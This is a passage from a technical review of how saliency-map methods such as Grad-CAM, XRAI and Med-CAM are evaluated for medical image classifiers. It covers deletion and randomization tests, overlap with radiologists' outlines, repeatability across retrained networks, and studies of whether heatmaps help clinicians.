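The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly and detected only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map should be faithful to a model whatever the model's accuracy, but they accept that the ranking of the methods may differ for stronger models. A good deletion score is little evidence that a diagnosis is correct. If the model mistakes a harmless lesion for cancer, a map that correctly marks the patches behind the mistake still gets a good score.

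Two methods can also have the same score and still produce different maps. Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights from all the layers with gradients, but their maps for a woman without a lesion were noticeably different. A doctor could not use the scores to decide which map to believe.

### Why removal can mislead

Attention masking removes patches without painting over them, but a scan with half its patches missing is still unusual, and the prediction may change for that reason alone, as it may with the black patches. Attention masking also works only for transformers, so researchers who test convolutional networks have to choose a replacement for the missing pixels.

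Removal tests are also unreliable when more than one feature in the image is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either shadow alone is enough for a high score. The score stays high when one shadow is deleted, so a test that deletes only the hottest region would wrongly reject a map that marks that shadow. Zhou and colleagues point out that whichever feature the test removed first would appear useless.

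In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) illustrate how hard such results are to interpret. They applied Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM to a lesion-detection model run on artificial mammograms. In two examples, they removed the hottest region and ran the model again, and the prediction did not change. They interpret one example as low fidelity because the heatmap also stayed much the same, and the other as high fidelity because the heatmap changed a lot. The second interpretation is doubtful, because the unchanged prediction could mean either that the model did not need the hottest region or that it had other evidence, and a large change in the heatmap does not show which.

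One proposed solution is to delete the top-ranked pixels from all the training images, train a new model on them and measure how much accuracy drops. Images with missing parts then resemble the new model's training data. But if the original model used only one feature and the new model does equally well with a different one, the test will reject a correct map, as Zhou and colleagues explain. The test also produces one result for a method across a whole dataset, so it cannot assess an individual patient's map.

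Deletion scores exist for individual images, but they may be too inconsistent to choose a method for one patient. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ranked four saliency methods and an edge detector on each of 10,000 small photographs. Grad-CAM was not among them. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

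where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order for every image and 0 if the order is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which often ranked low. At 0.37, the rankings disagreed 63% as much as they would by chance. The method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for the next image.

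The average rankings were not stable either. Gradient times input was best when the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP was best when they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, which should leave the prediction unchanged for as long as possible, the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector ignores the model, but it gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over these removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network, and they warn that such scores can be unreliable without claiming to prove that they always are.

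### The smallest part that keeps the prediction

A different approach is to look for a part of the image that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, do this by finding a mask $m$ that is close to 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for the rest. Despite its name, Med-CAM does not weight activation maps as Grad-CAM does. For each image $x$, it trains a small network for a few seconds to produce a mask that minimises

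$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{small}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

The first term is low if the masked image $m\odot x$ produces similar activations, similar probabilities and the same predicted class as the full image. The second favours a small mask with a clean outline. The third is low if the prediction stays the same when random content replaces everything outside the mask.

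The maps look much sharper than Grad-CAM's. On photographs of skin lesions, they follow the border closely, while Grad-CAM's patches spread onto healthy skin. Suhail and colleagues support this comparison with example pictures, not deletion scores or other measurements. They describe the masks as minimal and guaranteed to preserve the diagnosis, but the formula only favors these properties and doesn't guarantee them. The size of the mask depends on the weights $\lambda$, which they set differently for skin photographs and tissue slides. A user can at least run the model on the masked image to check whether the diagnosis stays the same.

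For one patient, a successful mask shows that part of the image is enough for the model to reach the same result, which Grad-CAM does not show. But the mask doesn't show that the model needed that part. For the patient with pneumonia in both lungs, a small mask might contain only one shadow, even though deleting that shadow would not change the prediction.

The mask can also hide evidence against the diagnosis. On the skin photographs, the classifier's average confidence rose from 75% for the full images to 93% for the masked ones, and on slides of breast tissue it rose from 85% to 96%. Suhail and colleagues present this as an improvement, but a faithful explanation of the original prediction should preserve the model's uncertainty. The network from the earlier three-patient example shows how confidence can rise. A patient with a response of 4 in channel 1 and 1 in channel 2, which counts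 against the disease, has a score of $8-1-6=1$ and a probability of 73%. A mask that keeps only the evidence in favour raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%, and the doctor no longer sees the evidence against the disease.

Med-CAM always looks for a small, sharp region that preserves the class the model predicted, even when that prediction is wrong. The skin classifier was wrong on about 15% of test images, and a reader couldn't tell from the mask alone which predictions those were.

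A developer could make the method more informative by also fitting a mask for a rival diagnosis. If the classifier labels a lesion as melanoma, the developer could search for an equally small part of the photograph that makes it predict a harmless mole. If the search succeeds, the melanoma mask is weak evidence for melanoma over a mole, because the method can find support for either. If it fails, the mask shows something about the image that favours melanoma, though a doctor would still have to judge whether it is a good medical reason.

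## Comparisons with radiologists' outlines and between retrained models

In many medical papers, researchers check a heatmap by looking at whether the red area falls on the disease, without planting a cue or deleting anything. If the image already has an outline of the disease, they can also measure how much the heatmap overlaps it. A high overlap makes the heatmap plausible but not necessarily faithful, and the score can be high for reasons unrelated to the model.

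### Eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, XRAI, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. They used two datasets of chest X-rays. The first had 10,675 images, some showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse) with the affected area outlined. The second had 14,863 images, with boxes drawn around any pneumonia. On each dataset they trained an Inception v3 and a DenseNet121 to detect whether the disease was present, without showing them the outlines or boxes.

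The researchers measured how well each method's maps overlapped with the disease. They also tested whether scrambling the network changed the maps, and whether a second network of the same design, or one of a different design, gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one of these four tests.

To measure overlap, they treated the heatmap as a classifier of pixels. One picks a threshold, counts every pixel above it as "disease", and compares the result with the outline. Precision is the fraction of the selected pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the fraction of the outline that the selected pixels cover. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The score is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

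$$\text{AUPRC}=\int_0^1 \text{precision}\;d(\text{recall})$$

Suppose a picture has ten cells, two of them diseased, and a map ranks the diseased cells second and fifth. When the threshold reaches the first diseased cell, one of the two selected cells is correct, so precision is 0.5. When it reaches the other, two of five are correct, so precision is 0.4. Each step covers half of the outline, so the score is the average of the two precisions, 0.45. A map that ranked the diseased cells first and second would score 1. In a picture with many pixels, a random ranking scores about the fraction of the picture that the disease covers. Scores therefore tend to be higher for large boxes than for thin outlines, and the pneumonia and pneumothorax results are not directly comparable.

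### One outline for every patient

The most informative comparison in the study is with a map that ignores the patient. Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images. With $G_{k,i}$ equal to 1 if pixel $i$ lies inside the outline for patient $k$ and 0 otherwise, the average over $n$ outlines is

$$m_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}G_{k,i}$$

A single picture served as the heatmap for every patient in the test set. It shows where the disease usually is and does not depend on the patient's X-ray.

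| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, same for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average outline. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were not statistically different from the average outline, and the other four methods were worse. For pneumonia, the average outline beat all seven methods other than XRAI.

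The networks in the last row, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia, learned to locate the disease from the outlines. The U-Net classifies every pixel, and the RetinaNet draws boxes. XRAI's improvement over the average outline was about 31% of the U-Net's and about 41% of the RetinaNet's. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network if the aim is to locate disease, which is sensible when outlines are available for training.

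XRAI's pneumothorax maps were also much better for some patients than for others, which the average score does not show. The scores had a mean of 0.224 and a standard deviation of 0.240, a large spread for a score that cannot be negative. A doctor has no outline to compare a map with, and so cannot tell whether it is one of the better ones.

A fixed picture, used for every patient, can score well because a disease tends to appear in the same places. Suppose that pneumonia affected the lower left lung in half of all patients and the lower right lung in the other half. A map with both lower lungs in red would cover the disease in every patient without showing which lung was affected. A saliency method that tended to colour the lower lungs, whatever the reason, would score well in the same way.

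The study's supplement also reports the chance that a random pixel inside the box ranks above a random pixel outside it. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.890, only slightly above the average outline's 0.886. Grad-CAM scored 0.809, worse than the average outline on this measure too.

The comparison is a little unfair to the saliency methods. The average outline draws on thousands of expert drawings, while the classifiers learned only from labels for whole images. A map could contain real information about a patient and still lose to a picture that contains a lot of information about patients in general. To separate the two, a developer could compare each map $S_k$ with the patient's own outline and then with the outlines of other patients:

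$$\text{gain}=\underset{k}{\text{mean}}\;\text{AUPRC}(S_k,G_k)-\underset{k\neq l}{\text{mean}}\;\text{AUPRC}(S_k,G_l)$$

The average outline has a gain of zero because it is the same for every patient. A saliency method with a gain well above zero would have located something in the individual patient, even if its raw score were below 0.142.

Arun and colleagues also measured the overlap of maps from networks with scrambled weights. For pneumonia, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients maps overlapped with the boxes about as well after scrambling as before, and SmoothGrad maps overlapped better. A map can therefore overlap with the disease even if the network cannot recognise it. Grad-CAM and XRAI did better, because their maps overlapped more before scrambling than after on both datasets.

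### Grad-CAM against radiologists

Overlap scores are hard to judge without knowing how well people would do. A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, provides that comparison. Harvard Medical School announced it in October 2022 in *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others independently outlined the same findings. The second group's agreement with the first was the human benchmark.

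The researchers tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. They turned each heatmap into an outline by applying a threshold and measured intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

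They also recorded a hit whenever the hottest pixel fell inside the first group's outline. This measure is more lenient because a heatmap can score a hit without matching the outline's shape.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally performed best, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% below. The shortfall in hit rate matters more because Grad-CAM's coarse cells cannot fully explain it. The comparison covered only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so wrong diagnoses did not lower Grad-CAM's scores.

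The averages combine very different results for individual findings. For lung lesions, such as nodules, the IoU was 76% below the benchmark. For consolidation, where fluid fills part of the lung, it was 128% above, and Grad-CAM also outscored the radiologists on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Consolidation often has vague borders, so the two groups of radiologists probably outlined it differently, and a broad patch over the area could easily match one group's outline better than the other group's outline did.

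Grad-CAM did worst on small abnormalities and complicated shapes. The researchers scaled each property of the findings from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line relating it to IoU. The fitted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest finding to the largest, fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated, and fell by 0.26 from the most to the least rectangular. Some of this is geometry, since a 3 cm square patch centred exactly on a 1 cm square nodule has an IoU of only 1/9. But for lung lesions, the hit rate was also 66% below the benchmark, so many of the patches were in the wrong place.

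The network's accuracy did not reliably indicate how well its maps located findings. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

The overlap rose with the network's confidence (rank correlation 0.285 over all findings). The researchers suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. But the correlation is weak, and they calculated it on the full test set, including wrong predictions. The network is more often right when it is confident, and a heatmap for a finding that isn't there has no outline to overlap with, so some of the correlation may only reflect the accuracy of the predictions.

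### When the correct map misses the disease

All these scores treat the outline as the right answer, but a network may rely on something the radiologist did not outline. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube through the chest wall to drain the air. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax and that much of the tube may lie outside the outline. If a network had learned to look only for the tube, a faithful heatmap would mark the tube and its overlap score would be close to zero. The average outline, which does not depend on the network at all, would score 0.142 and so appear to be the better explanation.

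The faithful map would also be more useful to a developer, because it would reveal that the network might miss every patient who has not yet been treated. The developer could confirm this by testing the network on pneumothorax X-rays without tubes. Some other clues are not distinct objects in the image, as a tube is. Arun and colleagues mention that low lung volumes and the look of X-rays taken with a portable machine suggest that the patient is in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely. Radiologists' outlines do not contain these clues, and a small red patch could not represent them properly.

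A low overlap can therefore mean that the network ignored the disease or that the saliency method misrepresented the network. The study led by Rajpurkar, Lungren and Saporta has the same ambiguity, which its researchers acknowledge. High overlap is also ambiguous. A saliency method that mostly traces the outlines in the image might produce a convincing map over the collapsed lung even if the network relied on the tube.

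Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, and gave them a mean score of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. They judged that 95% of the maps at least partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality. But the model had classified all 100 X-rays correctly. If maps of its mistakes would have scored just as high, the rating could not help a doctor catch a mistake. The maps also focused at least partly on the lungs and the rest of the chest in 93% of cases, but these areas fill most of a chest X-ray, so that figure means little without a comparison such as the average outline. The PulmoX-Net paper recommends reading the maps only as coarse localisation.

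### Why XRAI failed the randomization test and guided backpropagation passed

Arun and colleagues' randomization results seem surprising given the other evidence. XRAI located disease best but failed the randomization test on both datasets. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although its maps had not changed at all in the 2018 tests.

Both results depend on the pass mark. The researchers scrambled Inception v3 from the top layer down and measured the SSIM between each map and the original. They also took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network and calculated their average SSIM. A method passed if scrambling the whole network made its maps less similar than this average. The idea is reasonable, since a map from a ruined network should resemble the original no more than a map of somebody else's X-ray does. But every method gets its own pass mark:

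| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after scrambling | Pass mark | Pneumonia: SSIM after scrambling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.173 (pass) | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (fail) | 0.314 | 0.253 (pass) | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.230 (fail) | 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (fail) | 0.501 | 0.324 (pass) | 0.600 |
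| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (pass) | 0.435 | 0.369 (pass) | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814 (fail) | 0.631 | 0.723 (fail) | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (pass) | 0.359 | 0.234 (pass) | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (pass) | 0.627 | 0.494 (pass) | 0.564 |

The plain gradient failed on pneumothorax with an SSIM of 0.250, while Guided Grad-CAM passed on pneumonia with 0.494. A method can pass more easily if its maps look alike for different patients, although such maps are less useful to a doctor.

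On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004. The SSIM values had a standard deviation of 0.076, so the average of 50 pairs has a standard error of about $0.076/\sqrt{50}\approx0.011$, and another 50 pairs could easily have reversed the result. The SSIM also fell below the pass mark only at the last step, when no layer at the bottom of the network still had its learned weights. This fits Nie and colleagues' experiments, in which guided backpropagation maps depended on the convolutional filters but hardly on the layers above them. The pass is therefore weak evidence for the method and does not overturn the 2018 result.

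Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by only 0.005, well within the margin of error, but passed much more clearly on pneumonia. The pass marks are the similarity expected between Grad-CAM maps of unrelated images, a figure the 2018 study lacked. They were 0.435 and 0.542 for these X-rays, so an SSIM of about 0.5 after scrambling the weights is not evidence that Grad-CAM maps don't depend on them.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) reported better evidence for Grad-CAM in a shorter paper on the pneumonia X-rays, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*. They used Spearman's rank correlation and the Dice score, another measure of overlap with the boxes. When they scrambled the network's weights, Grad-CAM's maps deteriorated greatly and those of the other methods did not. When they retrained the network on randomly flipped labels, Grad-CAM's overlap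 again fell, while XRAI's did not fall significantly. Grad-CAM therefore passes the label test on a realistic medical model as well as on tiny pictures.

XRAI probably fails in large part because its segments come from the image alone. Two XRAI maps of the same X-ray can therefore share many borders whatever the network has learned, while maps of two patients do not. This raises the SSIM after scrambling but not the pass mark. The segments may also explain XRAI's good overlap, since a patch of diseased lung often has a visible edge that the segmentation follows.

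In the full study, XRAI's maps overlapped more with the disease when the network was trained than when it was scrambled, so the ranking of segments must carry some information about the network. In the shorter paper, scrambling made no significant difference to the overlap. Some doubt about XRAI remains in either case, because a doctor who looked at its maps from a trained and a scrambled network would see two similar pictures and might find both convincing.

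### Training the same network again

Training a model twice produces two different networks because the starting weights are partly random and the images are presented in a random order. Arun and colleagues trained a second Inception v3 on each dataset and compared its maps with those of the first to measure what they call repeatability. They also compared Inception v3's maps with DenseNet121's to measure what they call reproducibility. On each dataset, the networks were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.889 to 0.909 for pneumothorax and 0.927 to 0.940 for pneumonia.

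XRAI had the most repeatable maps and SmoothGrad the least repeatable. Maps from two U-Nets trained to outline pneumothorax had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.976, and maps from two RetinaNets had 0.802. The U-Nets' score is inflated because their maps are mostly black. The researchers set a minimum SSIM of 0.5 for the saliency methods, reasoning that it is the midpoint of the scale. For pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM reached it when the two networks had the same design, and no method reached it when the designs differed. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI reached it in both comparisons, and guided backpropagation reached it only when the designs were the same.

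The midpoint is a poor standard, since maps of two different patients can also exceed it. It is more revealing to put XRAI's repeatability next to its results from the randomization test:

| Two XRAI maps compared | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient, network trained again | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same patient, different architecture | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Same patient, network scrambled | 0.814 | 0.723 |
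| Different patients, same network | 0.631 | 0.646 |

For pneumonia, the order is roughly what one would hope for, with the retrained network's map closest to the original. For pneumothorax, the scrambled network's map was closest, and the retrained network's map was barely closer than another patient's. SmoothGrad did even worse. Its pneumothorax maps of the same patient from two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.176, compared with 0.314 for maps of different patients from one network, so by this measure the maps depended more on the network than on the patient.

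The ranking of methods depends on the measure. In the shorter paper, Arun and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures by rank correlation, and they described the method as highly agnostic to architecture. XRAI scored higher on SSIM. Grad-CAM's maps had only 10×10 cells in these networks, so a change in one cell affects a noticeable part of the enlarged map, which may lower its SSIM.

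Low repeatability is not necessarily a fault in the saliency method. Networks can reach the same answer from different evidence. Suppose that two signs of pneumothorax, $u$ and $v$, always occur together, with both equal to 1 in patients who have the disease and 0 in everyone else. $u$ might be the visible edge of the collapsed lung and $v$ the dark area beyond it:

| Network's score | Score for a patient with the disease | Contribution of $u$ | Contribution of $v$ |
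|---|---|---|---|
| $2u$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $2v$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $u+v$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three networks make the same prediction for every patient, but faithful maps of them have to differ. A method that gave the same map for all three would be wrong about at least two of them. The differences between the maps would also be useful to know about, because the networks' predictions would differ for a patient who had one sign without the other.

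Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not be the same across models, but they consider some stability desirable. Their experiment cannot show how much of the instability came from the networks and how much from the saliency methods. One could separate the two by covering the same image regions for both networks. If their predictions changed in the same way but their maps differed, the difference would come from the method.

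High repeatability proves even less. The average outline would have an SSIM of 1 for any two networks, and so would an edge detector.

The practical consequence for a doctor is the same whichever explanation is correct. Hospitals update and replace their models. If a new model gives a patient the same result but moves the red patch to another part of the lung, the patch's location must depend at least partly on the model and not only on the patient's disease.

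The study led by Rajpurkar, Lungren and Saporta reduced this variation by averaging maps over 30 networks. A single network's maps had a lower IoU than the averaged maps for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six. Averaging makes sense if the hospital uses all 30 networks to make the prediction. If it uses only one, the average map partly explains the outputs of 29 networks that did not contribute to the prediction.

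### Different methods on one image

Two methods can also disagree about a single network and a single image. The relatives of Grad-CAM all start from the same activation maps but combine them with different weights. In the 2×2 example from the first section, two channels had responses of 4, 0, 2, 2 and 0, 2, 2, 4. Three methods give the following maps, after removing negative values and dividing by the largest:

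| Position | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Bottom left | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score, here weights the two channels equally and peaks where the other two methods show nothing. This result depends on the implementation. If the software first subtracted each channel's average, the value furthest from zero would be at the top left.

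Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, make this criticism of the whole family, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM. They write that the quantities in such maps are often heuristic and may depend on which activation maps the user selects and how someone has programmed the method. They propose to measure something narrower, how the predicted probabilities respond to very small changes in the image. For a network with two classes, let $s$ be the difference between the class scores and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the probabilities. The sensitivity is then

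$$F(x)=p_1p_2\,\nabla s(x)\,\nabla s(x)^{\top}$$

where $\nabla s(x)$ is the list of slopes of $s$ at every pixel. This quantity has an exact meaning, and adding the same function to both class scores, which can put any drawing into a gradient map, leaves it unchanged. But it describes only tiny changes. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that it does not divide the image into relevant and irrelevant anatomy, so it cannot settle which of several heatmaps a doctor should believe.

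Researchers often choose the map that looks best. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* compares several methods on a network that recognises three types of brain tumour. Based on a visual comparison with the tumour outlines, it favours Score-CAM and a fast version of XRAI and describes most of the other maps as coarse and noisy. For one patient with two areas of tumour, Score-CAM highlighted three. The third area might be an error by Score-CAM or something the network used. The outline shows only where the tumour is, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

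Agreement between heatmap methods is not much more reassuring. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* shows Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for a model that detects signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The maps cover five X-rays that the model correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal. The two methods generally marked similar regions and occasionally differed in extent and severity, so a doctor who took their agreement as confirmation of the model's finding would have been misled on some of the false alarms. Agreement may still be informative about the model, because two methods with different calculations are less likely to make the same error by accident. However, XRAI's overlays showed only regions above the 70th percentile, and this rule colours the top-ranked regions of every X-ray, even when the evidence there is weak.

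### Larger models

Better networks might improve overlap if it was poor because the networks had learned crude features. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested this with 11 models, from a DenseNet-121 with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million. They used chest X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumothorax and photographs of pets, all with outlines. They applied five methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP) and a method that shuffles patches between images. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

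For an outline containing *n* pixels, one of their measures takes the *n* top-ranked pixels and calculates the fraction that fall inside the outline. The other, which they introduce, also uses the sign of each pixel's value. A map scores higher when its values are positive inside the outline and negative outside it, so scattered values of the wrong sign lower the score.

In most of the statistical comparisons, deeper models and models with more parameters did not have better maps, and smaller models often matched or beat them. Pretraining on large image collections usually made the predictions more accurate and made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently improve the maps' overlap with the radiologists' outlines. The maps could therefore become more faithful to what the network had learned without becoming more plausible, meaning closer to the experts' outlines.

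The evidence is strongest within each family of convolutional networks, where the researchers trained models of different depths in the same way. Both transformers were pretrained, so comparing them with the smaller networks trained from scratch mixes the effects of size, design and pretraining. The largest model has 303 million parameters, which is small by current AI standards, and the result may not extend to much larger models.

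Cedro and Chlebus also found models that predicted well even though almost none of the highlighted area fell inside the outline. They suggest that accuracy alone may not show whether a model uses the outlined region. For pneumothorax, the outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ranking would put only about 1.4% of its top pixels inside them. A score near zero therefore looks much the same whether the map is noise or correctly shows that the model did not use the collapsed lung. Covering the outlined area and running the model again would help distinguish these cases. If the prediction stayed the same, the rest of the image was enough to produce it, and the map might have been accurate even though it missed the disease.

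## What happens when clinicians are shown heatmaps

How well a heatmap matches a radiologist's outline may not show whether it helps a doctor. To test whether heatmaps help, researchers give doctors cases with known diagnoses and compare their answers with and without the map. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) states that displaying heatmaps assumes a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. If so, doctors who see heatmaps should reject more of a model's wrong predictions and still accept its right ones.

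Testing the effect of heatmaps requires a comparison group of clinicians who see the model's prediction without the heatmap. If the only comparison is with clinicians who had no help, an improvement could have come from either the heatmap or the prediction.

### How much the heatmap adds to the prediction

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians and 623 people without medical training each judge 12 skin photographs with and without a model's help. (*Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026.) The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the prediction with the model's confidence, a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

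The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and they were right 69.7% of the time without help. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.3), and the Grad-CAM map raised it by 5.5 points (2.8 to 8.1).

The physicians had a harder task, naming the skin disease in their own words. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone produced the largest average gain, 25.8 points (16.8 to 34.9), but Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the four kinds of help, each tested with only about 38 physicians. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, which is true of the averages.

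Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians were given the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians also got image-based explanations. The abstract describes these explanations as "commonly used" but doesn't name the method.

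Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points (0.5 to 5.2) without explanations and by 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) with them. The explanations added about 1.5 points, but the intervals overlap so much that the true difference could easily be zero.

Two further studies used other saliency methods. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease on 1,796 retinal photographs, either unaided, with the model's grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients map. Ophthalmology 360 gives their accuracy for moderate or worse disease as 79%, 88% and 89% respectively. These are presumably the shares of diseased eyes that the doctors recognised, since it reports specificity separately. The review *Which explainable AI methods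 in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Adding the map brought no significant further improvement.

| Readers | Saliency method | Gain from prediction alone (points) | Gain from prediction and map (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Grad-CAM | 4.8 | 5.5 |
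| Hospital clinicians, standard model (Jabbour and colleagues) | Not named in the abstract | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Ophthalmologists (Sayres and colleagues) | Integrated Gradients | 9 | 10 |
| Neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad | 5.2 | 6.0 |

In every row, most of the gain came with the prediction, and the map added between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Four small differences in the same direction might reflect a small real benefit. But the neurosurgeons always saw the map last, after looking at the scan twice, and the physicians in the skin study did best on average without a map.

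Summaries of such studies can easily credit heatmaps with improvements that came from the model's predictions. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presents the retinal study as showing that explanations can increase accuracy and confidence, although clinicians gained nine of the ten points with the grades alone. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* notes that assistance also lowered accuracy for patients without the disease.

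The largest claimed benefit for Grad-CAM comes from a study with a much weaker design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. None of them saw the model's prediction without a heatmap, and much of the improvement might have come from reading the same images a second time.

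Reviews that count results find no consistent effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Some of the explanations were not heatmaps, and counting results gives careful and poor trials equal weight. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

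### Reliance on wrong predictions

Average accuracy can hide a harmful effect, because most of a good model's predictions are right and anything that makes readers agree with it more often will raise their average. Xu and colleagues therefore also report how much the lay people's accuracy changed when the model was right and when it was wrong:

| What the lay people saw | Model right (points) | Model wrong (points) |
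|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The Grad-CAM group gained slightly more from right predictions and lost slightly more from wrong ones, whereas a heatmap that exposed errors would have reduced that loss. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The written explanations had a clearer effect of the same kind, making people agree with the model more whether or not it was right.

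Whether such help is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If $a$ is the share of right predictions, $g$ the gain on those cases and $l$ the loss on the others, the overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

The model was right for 10 of every 12 photographs, so the Grad-CAM figures give a net gain of about 5.4 points. If people had reacted the same way to a model that was right less than 62% of the time, its help would have made them less accurate.

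Jabbour and colleagues tested reliance on wrong advice directly by using systematically biased models for three of the six AI-assisted cases. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the baseline (7.2 to 15.5) when shown without explanations and by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) when shown with them. The difference was 2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2). The explanations therefore gave no clear protection, but the results don't rule out that they prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy.

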